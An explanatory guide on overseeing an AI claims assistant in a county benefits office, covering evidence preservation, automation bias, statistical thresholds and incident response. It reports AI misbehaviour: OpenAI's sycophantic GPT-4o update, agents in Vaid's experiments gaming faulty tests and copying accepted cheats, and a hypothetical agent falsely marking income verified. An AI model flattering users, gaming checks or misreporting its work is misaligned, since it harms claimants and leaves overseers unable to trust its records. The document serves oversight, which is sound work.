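
A near miss should be recorded alongside actual harm because the system did the same thing in both cases, and only luck or an alert clerk prevented harm in the near miss.

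False reports and concealment are serious even when the assistant decided the claim correctly, because clerks and assessors rely on its notes and logs to check its work. If one "income verified" note turns out to be false, nobody can rely on the others until someone has checked a sample. The manager doesn't have to settle whether the system was deceptive or merely wrong, because her records are unreliable either way.

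A clerk usually can't see unfair treatment of a group in a single output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a decision is biased requires knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. Its example is a hiring tool whose provider promises minority candidates an impact ratio (the measure used in New York's hiring audits) of at least 0.8. Nobody can check that promise by reading one rejection. To detect unfair treatment, the county has to count results by group, and it should decide in advance how large a difference matters.

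### Save the evidence in the first hour

The clerk should first prevent further harm, for example by holding back the refusal letter. The next steps need no technical skill, but they are much harder a week later.

1. Save the exact input, including attachments, earlier messages in the same conversation and any notes the system could read. A screenshot alone may cut some of this off.
2. Save the whole output and the log of what the system did.
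3. Write down the time, the user's account and the model version. If the screen doesn't show the version, ask the vendor that day.
4. Repeat the identical request about ten times, each in a new session, and keep every answer. Use a test copy so that nothing changes a real claim.
5. Change one thing at a time, such as the claimant's name, the wording or the file format. If the fault disappears when typed text replaces a scanned letter, assessors will know where to start.
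6. Ask colleagues whether they have seen anything odd, before describing this case to them. Their answers are then less likely to be echoes of the first report.

Nobody should tidy up the original record or paste a claimant's details into another chatbot for an opinion.

If the output recurs when the clerk repeats the request, she has strong evidence of a fault. If it doesn't, she has learned much less, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A fault that appears once in 20 requests has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten repeats. For a fault that appears once in 200, the chance is 95%. Even that rarer fault would affect about ten of the county's 2,000 claims every month.

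The vendor may also have updated the model overnight, or the original answer may have depended on something earlier in the conversation. The manager should therefore file the case as "not reproduced" and keep it open, since a later report may supply the missing detail.

### What people catch and what they miss

This routine starts only if somebody notices the output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat noticing as a signal-detection problem, in which a person has to pick out faulty outputs from mostly sound ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach and lists obstacles, including badly designed screens, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training.

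Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell wrong from right and how much evidence they want before they object. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for someone checking AI work:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong outputs that the person flags, F is the share of correct outputs that she flags, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 80% becomes 0.84). If one clerk flags 80% of wrong decisions and 20% of right ones, and another flags 50% and 5%, their sensitivities are almost equal, at 1.68 and 1.64. But their criteria are 0 and 0.82, which means the second clerk misses more errors because she is more reluctant to object. Training her to recognise errors would help less than making it easier for her to speak up.

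The best threshold for flagging a decision depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind of mistake is. At the county's 2% error rate, right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If overlooking a wrong decision is 98 times as bad as a needless second look, the threshold is 49 ÷ 98, or 0.5. (The full formula also counts the value of correct calls.) A clerk should then flag a claim even if what she sees is only half as likely to appear with a wrong decision as with a right one, and most of her flags should turn out to be unnecessary.

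People often accept faulty work when it looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks each to complete with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that passing did not guarantee correct code. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

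In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but often their checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a member's charges and ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work would not. The county's clerks can do a similar check by entering a claim whose right answer they already know.

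Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Biased recommendations are also hard to notice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five applicants for interview, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. HR Dive reports that participants followed a moderate bias closely and departed only slightly from a severe one.

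People do better when they see figures for each group. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 70 job seekers and human resources staff a dashboard of results from a job-matching system. Forty-two named the worst-treated group, and only four named the wrong one. Most of the others gave vague answers, such as "gender" instead of "women". But those who succeeded did not understand the fairness measures any better than those who failed. The dashboard can therefore help a lay person find a disparity, but not necessarily explain it or decide what to do about it.

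Professional experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Training in AI does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT advice with planted errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who received sound advice.

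People may notice a fault and still not change their decision. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave flawed AI answers lower ratings, yet their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after reading those answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If a clerk can accept a recommendation with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the clerk will leave some errors unreported.

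Some studies found much less of this deference, which researchers call automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. That total includes assessments in which the AI was right, so the percentage is not comparable with the radiologists' figure. The pathologists also made their own estimate first, which may have protected them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the public and people at the US Military Academy, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An office can therefore have clerks who overrule good recommendations as well as clerks who accept bad ones.

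Lay people seem best at catching faults they can see directly, such as an error message, an absurd answer or a gap between groups on a chart. They are more likely to miss a plausible answer that breaks one requirement, an omission like the missing refunds, or a moderate bias spread over hundreds of decisions. A month with no reported faults is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is working well. The manager can find out how much her clerks miss by adding 20 old claims with known errors to a practice batch and counting how many they flag.

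### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

People sometimes notice a fault but cannot measure it. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. OpenAI thought that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, which is a model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or their interests. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

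Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experts at the company also talked to the model, in what staff called "vibe checks", and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy that might have explained their unease.

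OpenAI then chose the favourable numbers over what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger, and it replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

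OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests looked good. It also admitted that its release notes contained too little detail and that it had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A customer who noticed strange replies that weekend would have had trouble connecting them to a new version, and by Wednesday could not have reproduced them because the old version was back.

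### How much weight an unquantified worry deserves

The A/B test could not have settled the testers' worry, because it measured whether users liked the model. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model might score as well as a sound one, or better. When somebody says a system feels wrong and a colleague replies that the figures are fine, the manager should ask whether the figures would look different if the worry were justified. If they would look the same, the figures are not a reason to dismiss the worry.

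Suppose that five of 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about three of the faulty updates and 15 of the 95 sound ones. When testers are uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is 3 in 18, or 17%, compared with 5% for all updates. Favourable ratings do not reduce the 17% if faulty updates are rated as highly as sound ones. A 17% chance is too low to conclude that the update is faulty, but it easily justifies a few days' delay and a targeted test.

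OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, and people rarely write long accounts of false alarms. One case therefore does not show that every hunch should block an update. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts it as a false alarm when a checker stops work although no written rule has been broken, and recommends raising the matter with whoever has the authority to decide.

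At the county, a clerk's worry should lead to a written note and a quick test. If a clerk says the assistant has started to sound "too sure of itself", the manager can ask for three examples and have someone compare 20 recent explanations with 20 from before the last update, without knowing which are which. She should give the worry more weight if a second clerk raised it independently, or if waiting would do little harm because the county has not yet switched on the new version.

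### When one bad output can spread

When several AI agents work together, one strange output may also be a sign of others. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with little human direction, and agents in a team often read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads this way. The experiments used 20,111 agents, each a separate session of an AI model, and Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it.

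Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting that the task was impossible, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the faulty test's expected answer.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and marked it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In these teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

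Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. A vendor could introduce the same problem by telling its agents that a claim is complete once every box has an entry.

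Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the file cheated anyway. In another experiment, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which a rejection removes, but that they can still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test.

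Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the file did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the file had already marked it as accepted.

The results may not carry over to benefit claims. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Other models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The manager should ask which model her vendor's agents use and whether anyone has tested them as a team.

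Still, the experiments are a good reason to look further after one incident. Suppose the vendor replaced the assistant with a team of agents that share case notes, and a clerk found that one agent had marked a claimant's income as verified without opening the payslips. Correcting that claim would leave the note where other agents could read it. Testing the agent alone could also be misleading, since most of Vaid's agents behaved well when they worked alone.

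The manager should ask the vendor to save a copy of the shared notes as they stood at the time, and then to do the following:

- List every agent that could have read the false entry, and check their work first. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.
- Check a random sample of the other agents' work, in case the same shortcut arose separately.
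- Move the false entry out of the shared notes and keep it where only investigators can see it.
- Restart the affected agents in new sessions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.
- Change the check that let the false entry through, for example by requiring evidence that the agent opened the payslips.

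Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the shared record stops it from spreading. The clerks should therefore re-check a sample of the claims that the agents process after the clean-up and look for income marked as verified without a payslip.

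## Set numerical thresholds before looking at the data

The county manager has to decide how many errors are too many before she sees the results of the monthly re-check, because she may be tempted to explain away a worrying count. The sponsor of a clinical trial, usually a drug company, has a stronger temptation to explain away bad results because it wants the drug to work. To guard against this, interim results are given to people who do not run the trial, and the results that would matter are agreed in advance.

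### Who judges a trial's interim results

These people form a data monitoring committee. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, describes it as a group of experts who regularly review the accumulating data and recommend whether the sponsor should continue, modify or stop the trial. Often only the committee knows how patients on the new drug are doing compared with the others, so the people running the trial cannot adjust it to suit the results.

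Most committee members are doctors in the relevant field, and at least one is a statistician. The sponsor appoints them and may pay them for the work, but they should have no other continuing financial tie to it or to its direct competitors. FDA also advises against appointing people with known strong views on the treatment. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, but FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk serious harm or death.

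A written charter sets out the committee's questions, its meeting schedule, the data it will see and the recommendations it can make. Everyone should agree the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. For trials whose design may change partway through, the guidance also recommends discussing hypothetical results with the sponsor beforehand, to check that everyone finds the planned response reasonable. A county could do this in an hour, for example by discussing whether the office would still call in assessors if the re-check found 11 errors a week before the budget vote.

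The committee makes a recommendation, which the sponsor may follow or not, and tells the sponsor as little as possible, such as "continue the trial unchanged" (Asikanius, Hofner and colleagues, 2024, *Clinical trials with interim analyses*). Some trials give the decision to a second body. In the trial protocol *Antibiotic Review Kit for Hospitals (ARK-Hospital)*, the monitoring committee advises and an independent steering committee decides.

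The county's elected board could copy the basic arrangement by asking three people who neither chose nor run the assistant to receive the monthly counts directly. One of them should know some statistics.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Trials usually judge results by a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. If it has none, a single test at p < 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the committee applies the same test at five equally spaced points in the trial, the chance of at least one false positive rises to about 14%. (The EQUATOR Network's *16b. Interim analyses and stopping criteria* gives 19% for five looks, but that is the figure for ten.) The chance would be 23% across five separate trials, but it is lower within one trial because each look includes the patients from earlier looks.

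*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) shows how this happens with a simulated trial of a treatment that does nothing. About 40% of the way through, with 143 patients in each group, 45 had recovered in one group and 29 in the other. The p-value was 0.042, so a sponsor who stopped there would have announced a success. At the end of the trial, the same gap of 16 patients gave a p-value of 0.212.

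### Three stopping boundaries

Statisticians solve the problem by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk stays close to 5%. The three best-known methods divide up that risk differently. With five looks, the p-value has to fall below these levels:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
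| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 (final) | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. This makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end must meet a threshold much stricter than 0.05.

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the rule behind it. At look k out of K, the difference between the groups, divided by its standard error, must exceed:

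c × √(K ÷ k)

For five looks, c is 2.04, so the difference must reach 4.56 standard errors at the first look and 2.04 at the last. A stricter early threshold suits trials because early results are the least stable.

The Haybittle–Peto rule requires p < 0.001 at every interim look and leaves the final test almost unchanged. The total false-positive risk rises slightly above 5%, so some trials use 0.049 at the end. Its advantage is simplicity. The *Antibiotic Review Kit for Hospitals (ARK-Hospital)* protocol uses it so that the committee can meet as often as the data require, without fixing the number of meetings in advance.

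Committees generally treat the boundaries as guidelines, since a p-value for one outcome leaves out side effects, other outcomes and results from other trials. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of the Alzheimer's drug atabecestat that had no formal boundary for effectiveness. It ended after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 people because some had serious rises in liver enzymes. *Study protocol for a cluster randomised trial of sterile glove and instrument* calls for the trial's committee to report "proof beyond reasonable doubt", but states that nobody can specify the criteria for it precisely. According to the EQUATOR Network, though, some researchers treat a boundary as a definite stopping point.

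The county should be stricter about this than most trials, because independent experts are the first to interpret a trial's boundary, while in a benefits office the person with discretion may be the manager who bought the assistant. The office should make the agreed action automatic and let only the independent panel cancel it, with written reasons. The office can always act below the threshold if something else is worrying.

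### Reporting serious surprises without statistics

Drug trial sponsors must report some adverse events without waiting for an interim analysis. The US regulation, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, requires a sponsor to notify the regulator and all participating investigators of an event if it is serious and unexpected and there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it. The sponsor has 15 calendar days after determining that the event qualifies, or seven days after first receiving the information if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

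The amount of evidence the sponsor needs depends on how common the event is without the drug. One case is enough for an event that is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. One or more cases can also be enough for an event that is rare among the patients but not strongly associated with drugs, such as a ruptured tendon. For common events, such as heart attacks in a trial of elderly people, the sponsor has to show that they occur more often with the drug than in a comparison group, because any one case might have happened anyway.

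An event is "unexpected" if the investigator's brochure, the sponsor's document listing the drug's known risks, does not list it at that severity or in that much detail. If the brochure mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue is unexpected. The county can use a vendor's list of known failures in the same way, as an additional test alongside the single-event triggers described earlier. If the list includes "misreads irregular wages" and the assistant invents a wage for someone who has none, the clerk should report a new fault.

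Under the regulation, a report is also not an admission that the drug caused the harm. A county could put the same provision in its contract to give the vendor less reason to argue about each report.

### Setting the county's monthly threshold

The monthly re-check normally finds four errors in 200 claims, or 2%, but the count would vary even if nothing changed. If each claim has the same independent chance of being wrong, the probability of exactly k errors is:

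C(200, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k claims out of 200. She can calculate the chance of nine or more by typing =1-BINOM.DIST(8,200,0.02,TRUE) into a spreadsheet, which gives 2.0%. The table compares possible thresholds. Its last two columns show the results if the true error rate has doubled to 4%.

| Act when the count reaches | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Catches a doubled rate in a given month | Catches it within three months |
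|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0% | 22% | 41% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 3% | 18% | 45% |
| 12 | 0.08% | 0.9% | 11% | 29% |

The jump from 2% to 22% again comes from repeated looks. The problem is worse here than in a trial because each monthly count covers new claims and so adds a fresh chance of a false alarm.

A threshold of 12 is about as strict as Haybittle–Peto's p < 0.001. It would almost never raise a false alarm, but if the error rate doubled, there would be a 26% chance of no alarm for a whole year. By then the assistant would have got about 480 more claims seriously wrong than usual. The threshold is much more reliable for large changes. If the rate quadrupled to 8%, it would raise an alarm in 88% of months, compared with 98% for a threshold of nine.

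A borrowed rule of thumb can mislead when counts are this small. *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way* describes a committee that could recommend stopping if serious adverse events exceeded those in the comparison period by three standard errors. For the county, three standard errors above four is about ten. The chance of ten or more errors is 0.7%, higher than the 0.13% a bell curve gives, because the distribution of small counts is lopsided.

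All these figures depend on the 2% error rate. If that rate comes from one year of re-checks, with 48 errors in 2,400 claims, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.5% and 2.6%. At 2.5%, a threshold of nine has a 56% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Errors with a shared cause also tend to occur together, which makes the monthly count vary more than the formula allows. The manager should test her threshold on past months before adopting it. If a threshold of nine would have been reached four times in two years with no real problem, it is too low for her office.

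### Counting for longer or checking more claims

She can get a better trade-off by collecting more evidence, most easily by adding up three months. In 600 claims she expects 12 errors, or 24 if the rate has doubled, and those are easier to tell apart than four and eight. A quarterly total also shows a steady rise that no single month reveals. For example, monthly counts of seven, six and seven add up to 20, though none reaches nine.

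She can also re-check more claims each month, which takes 15 minutes of staff time per claim. Or she can keep the sample at 200 and draw another 400 claims from the same month only if the first count reaches nine.

| Rule | Staff hours a month | At least one false alarm in a year | Catches a doubled rate in a given month | Catches it within three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 200 | 50 | 22% | 41% | 79% |
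| 12 in 200 | 50 | 0.9% | 11% | 29% |
| 20 in 600, added up each quarter | 50 | 8% | Not applicable | 83% |
| 15 in 400 | 100 | 18% | 64% | 95% |
| 20 in 600, all in one month | 150 | 22% | 83% | Over 99% |
| 9 in 200, then 13 in a further 400 | 50, plus 100 after a first alarm | 1.5% | 33% | 70% |

The last rule looks like the best choice. It gives nearly as few false alarms as a threshold of 12, but is three times as likely to catch a doubled rate in a given month. If nothing is wrong, staff will draw the extra 400 claims only about once every four years. The manager should set both numbers in advance, because otherwise she could keep drawing claims until the result looked reassuring.

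The quarterly total works well alongside it. The total's 83% figure is based on the rate doubling at the start of the quarter, and the total can be slow to show a change that came later.

Different error counts can prompt different actions. FDA notes that a committee may need stronger evidence to recommend ending a trial than a sponsor needs to report a possible risk. At the county, nine errors could prompt the extra re-check and a letter to the vendor, and 13 in the further 400 could prompt a request for an outside assessment. Twelve in the original 200 could still suspend the assistant at once. Even then, the count shows only that something has probably changed. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the international standard for running trials, similarly has sponsors set acceptable ranges beforehand and investigate whether there is a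 systemic problem when a measurement goes outside its range.

### When sensible triggers barely work

The calculations above show how often a count will cross a threshold by chance, but not whether crossing it is a good sign of a serious fault. Very few people have tested that for any kind of trigger. The best test comes from clinical trials. A large trial may run at more than 100 hospitals, and its central office often uses warning signs in the data to decide which to inspect.

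Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested this practice in three large cancer trials run from University College London. Their study, TEMPER, used the trials' existing triggers but made some thresholds more exact. One trigger fired when a hospital had returned less than 80% of its expected forms and more than 20 were outstanding. Others covered slow answers to questions about data, departures from protocol, and unusually high or low numbers of serious adverse events. Staff could also record a "general concern".

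Each time staff picked a hospital with many triggers, software matched it to one with few triggers, a similar number of patients and a similar time since its first patient had joined. Inspectors visited both hospitals, usually within four weeks of each other, and made the same planned checks. They completed 42 pairs between 2013 and 2016. The flagged hospitals had set off four triggers on average, and the matched hospitals had set off 0.8.

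The inspectors found at least one new major or critical problem at 37 of the 42 flagged hospitals (88%) and at 34 of the 42 others (81%). This seven-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −8 to +23). Stenning and colleagues had designed the study to detect a difference of 30 points.

Inspectors found serious problems at 88% of flagged hospitals, and almost as often at the matched hospitals, which were picked because they had set off few triggers. Without that comparison, a manager would probably have concluded from the 88% figure that the system worked.

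The result depends on whether re-consent findings count as problems. Re-consent means asking patients to sign a new form after the trial updates its information, often because of a minor change in known side effects, and many of the findings concerned it. Before anyone had analysed the results, a review committee recommended a second analysis without these findings. In that analysis, 86% of flagged hospitals and 60% of the others had serious problems, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Critical problems, the most serious grade, were also more common at flagged hospitals (36% against 19%), though chance could explain that gap. The triggers therefore probably helped somewhat to identify hospitals with the more important problems. But even in this more favourable analysis, inspectors who visited only flagged hospitals would have missed serious problems at most of the others.

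Only three individual triggers had even a modest link with what inspectors found: slow answers to data questions, protocol departures and "general concern". Low form return and high recruitment, both common triggers, had no clear value. Some triggers, including those for adverse events, fired too rarely to judge. Staff's subjective concern did as well as most of the numerical triggers, but Stenning and colleagues did not adjust for testing so many triggers, so some of these links may be due to chance.

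The study has other limits. It covered three similar trials from one research unit, and the inspectors knew which hospitals had set off the triggers, although the committee that reviewed the grading of serious findings did not. It also examined hospitals' paperwork and conduct, so its results may not apply to AI. Still, experienced trial staff had chosen these triggers, and most of them were of little use in locating problems. An overseer should not assume that complaints, slow vendor replies or clerks' overrides work any better until someone has checked.

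The county can run a small version of TEMPER. Whenever a trigger leads to an extra re-check of 400 claims, staff should also re-check 400 claims from a randomly chosen month in which no trigger fired. If they find as many errors in the months without a trigger, the trigger does little to identify months with more errors. A few comparisons will give only a rough answer, so counties using the same assistant would learn more by pooling their comparisons.

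### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

A drug normally stays the same during a trial. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, if a sponsor significantly changes the formulation, the results of any further studies needed to check the effect should be available before patients receive the new version. But a vendor may replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight, and if that happens mid-quarter, the county's quarterly total will mix two systems. If an update doubled the error rate after two normal months, the total for the quarter would have less than a one in five chance of reaching 20. The manager should therefore start a new total with each version. If the vendor changes models every two months, no version will last a full quarter, and she will have to rely on larger monthly samples.

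Trials also have a control group, whose members join at the same time as those who get the drug, whereas the county compares this month's errors with last year's. A new claim form or a wave of layoffs could make claims harder and raise the error count even if the assistant is no worse than before. Ciolino and colleagues warn of the same bias in trials that use historical rates, and point out that a control group can show when adverse events are rising for everyone.

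The county could create a control group by having clerks decide 100 random claims a month without seeing the assistant's recommendation. If the clerks' errors also rise, the claims are probably the cause. But at a 2% error rate, 100 claims would produce only about two errors, so the comparison would take many months. After an update, it is quicker to run the same few hundred claims through the old and new versions and examine only those on which they disagree. This is one reason to require the vendor to keep the previous version available.

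Finally, a trial has an agreed outcome, such as death or a stroke, and often a separate committee that decides whether each case meets the definition without knowing which treatment the patient had. "Seriously wrong" is vaguer. If a newspaper reports on a family that lost its home, clerks may start to mark doubtful decisions as serious, and the count will rise even if the assistant hasn't changed. The office should define a serious error in writing, with a dozen real examples. It should also mix some claims from earlier months into each re-check, with the dates and previous verdicts hidden. If the clerks find more serious errors in those claims than they did the first time, their standard has changed.

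## Grade severity and set deadlines

Even with good thresholds, the county manager has to decide how fast to act and whom to call. Software companies face the same decisions when a service breaks, so they grade each incident by severity and set a deadline for each grade.

### How software teams decide to call for help

Teams usually grade an incident by its effect because they can see the effect at once, while finding the cause may take weeks. A new claim form and a model defect could each cause a dozen wrong refusals, and the affected families would need help equally fast.

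When staff can't agree on a level, they should choose the higher one. PagerDuty, a company that sells alerting software, gives this rule in its public guide to incident response and advises leaving any argument about the level until after the incident. The higher level may waste an afternoon if it proves unnecessary, but people can go without help for days if the level is too low. If staff rate everything at the top level, though, colleagues will stop hurrying, so the manager should lower the level as soon as the evidence allows and write down the reason.

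Any clerk should be able to report a problem, but one named person, with a deputy for holidays, should declare the incident. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any OpenAI employee can flag suspected misbehaviour by a model, and that employees who are overruled about disclosing a case can go to senior leadership. The county's clerks need a similar route to the independent panel that receives the monthly counts, in case the manager is reluctant to declare an incident in a system she bought.

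Teams also escalate when a deadline passes. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* advises declaring an incident if a second team has to help, if customers can see the fault, or if an hour of concentrated work has not solved it. The time limit is useful because people working on a problem often believe they are about to fix it. A benefits office could set its limit at two working days.

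The current incident-response guide from the US standards agency NIST, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), recommends coordinating with relevant third parties once someone has declared an incident, but leaves most of the procedure to each organisation. The 2012 edition was more specific. It graded incidents partly by how hard they were to recover from, and called for outside help when an organisation could not predict how long recovery would take. The manager can apply the same test by asking the vendor when it will have an explanation. If the vendor can't give a date, she should consider calling in assessors.

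### Error budgets and burn rates

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* describes a way to decide how urgent a rising error rate is. An SLO, or service-level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the failures that the team will tolerate in that time. The burn rate measures how fast the service is using up the budget:

burn rate = observed error rate ÷ tolerated error rate

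Suppose the county tolerates its usual 2%, or 40 seriously wrong decisions a month, and claims arrive evenly over 30 days. At a burn rate of 6, 12% of decisions are seriously wrong, and one day uses a fifth of the monthly budget (6 ÷ 30), or 8 wrong decisions.

| Burn rate | Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions a day | Time until the month's budget is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.3 | 30 days |
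| 2 | 4% | 2.7 | 15 days |
| 6 | 12% | 8 | 5 days |
| 50 | 100% | 67 | 14 hours |

Staff must still correct every wrong decision they find, even when the total is within budget. The budget does not cover events that call for action after one case, such as a payment stopped without permission.

Google suggests calling an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of its monthly error budget in an hour or 5% in six hours. If it uses 10% in three days, someone can look into it on the next working day. A team needs several alarms because any single one misses some problems. For example, an hourly alarm set at a burn rate of 36 does not go off at 35, although that rate would use up the whole budget in 20.5 hours. It is also a mistake for an alarm to wait until a problem has lasted for a set time without a break. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten.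 An alarm that requires ten unbroken minutes of errors never goes off, even though each failure uses almost 12% of the month's budget.

### Why a short window needs a long one

An alarm also needs a window, the period over which it averages the errors. For example, a state agency might use the same assistant for far more claims, re-check 200 of them every day, and set an alarm for a burn rate above 1.5.

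With a one-day window, the alarm goes off when the re-check finds seven or more errors, which would happen by chance on about three days a month. False alarms are rare with a seven-day window, but the alarm is slow to stop. If a faulty update pushes the burn rate to 6 on Monday and the vendor fixes it that night, the average for the week is still about 1.7, so the alarm may keep sounding until the following Monday.

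Google therefore recommends requiring both windows to exceed the threshold, with the short one about a twelfth as long as the long one. The long window shows that the problem is big enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still going on. With windows of seven days and one day, the short window is proportionally a little longer, but the agency's alarm would normally still stop on Tuesday. The agency would still have to find and correct Monday's wrong decisions, because a family that has received a refusal letter may never apply again, unlike a failed web request, which often succeeds on a second try.

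The county has too few claims to use daily burn rates. Its 200 monthly re-checks come to about seven a day, so a single error gives a rate of 14% and a burn rate of 7. At the normal error rate, that would happen about four days a month. Google warns of the same problem in services with little traffic and suggests several remedies, which the county could adapt:

- Run the same 100 old claims through a test copy every morning and look for changed answers. This can miss a fault that affects only new kinds of claim.
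- Pool results with other counties that use the same product. A complete failure in one small office may then be hard to see in the total.
- Reduce the harm from each error, for instance by holding refusal letters for three days so that staff can withdraw them.
- Use a longer window, such as the monthly and quarterly counts.

Google also accepts that a team may want to investigate every failure if each one has serious consequences and nobody will retry the request. In that case, an alarm based on the error rate comes too late.

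### Alert fatigue

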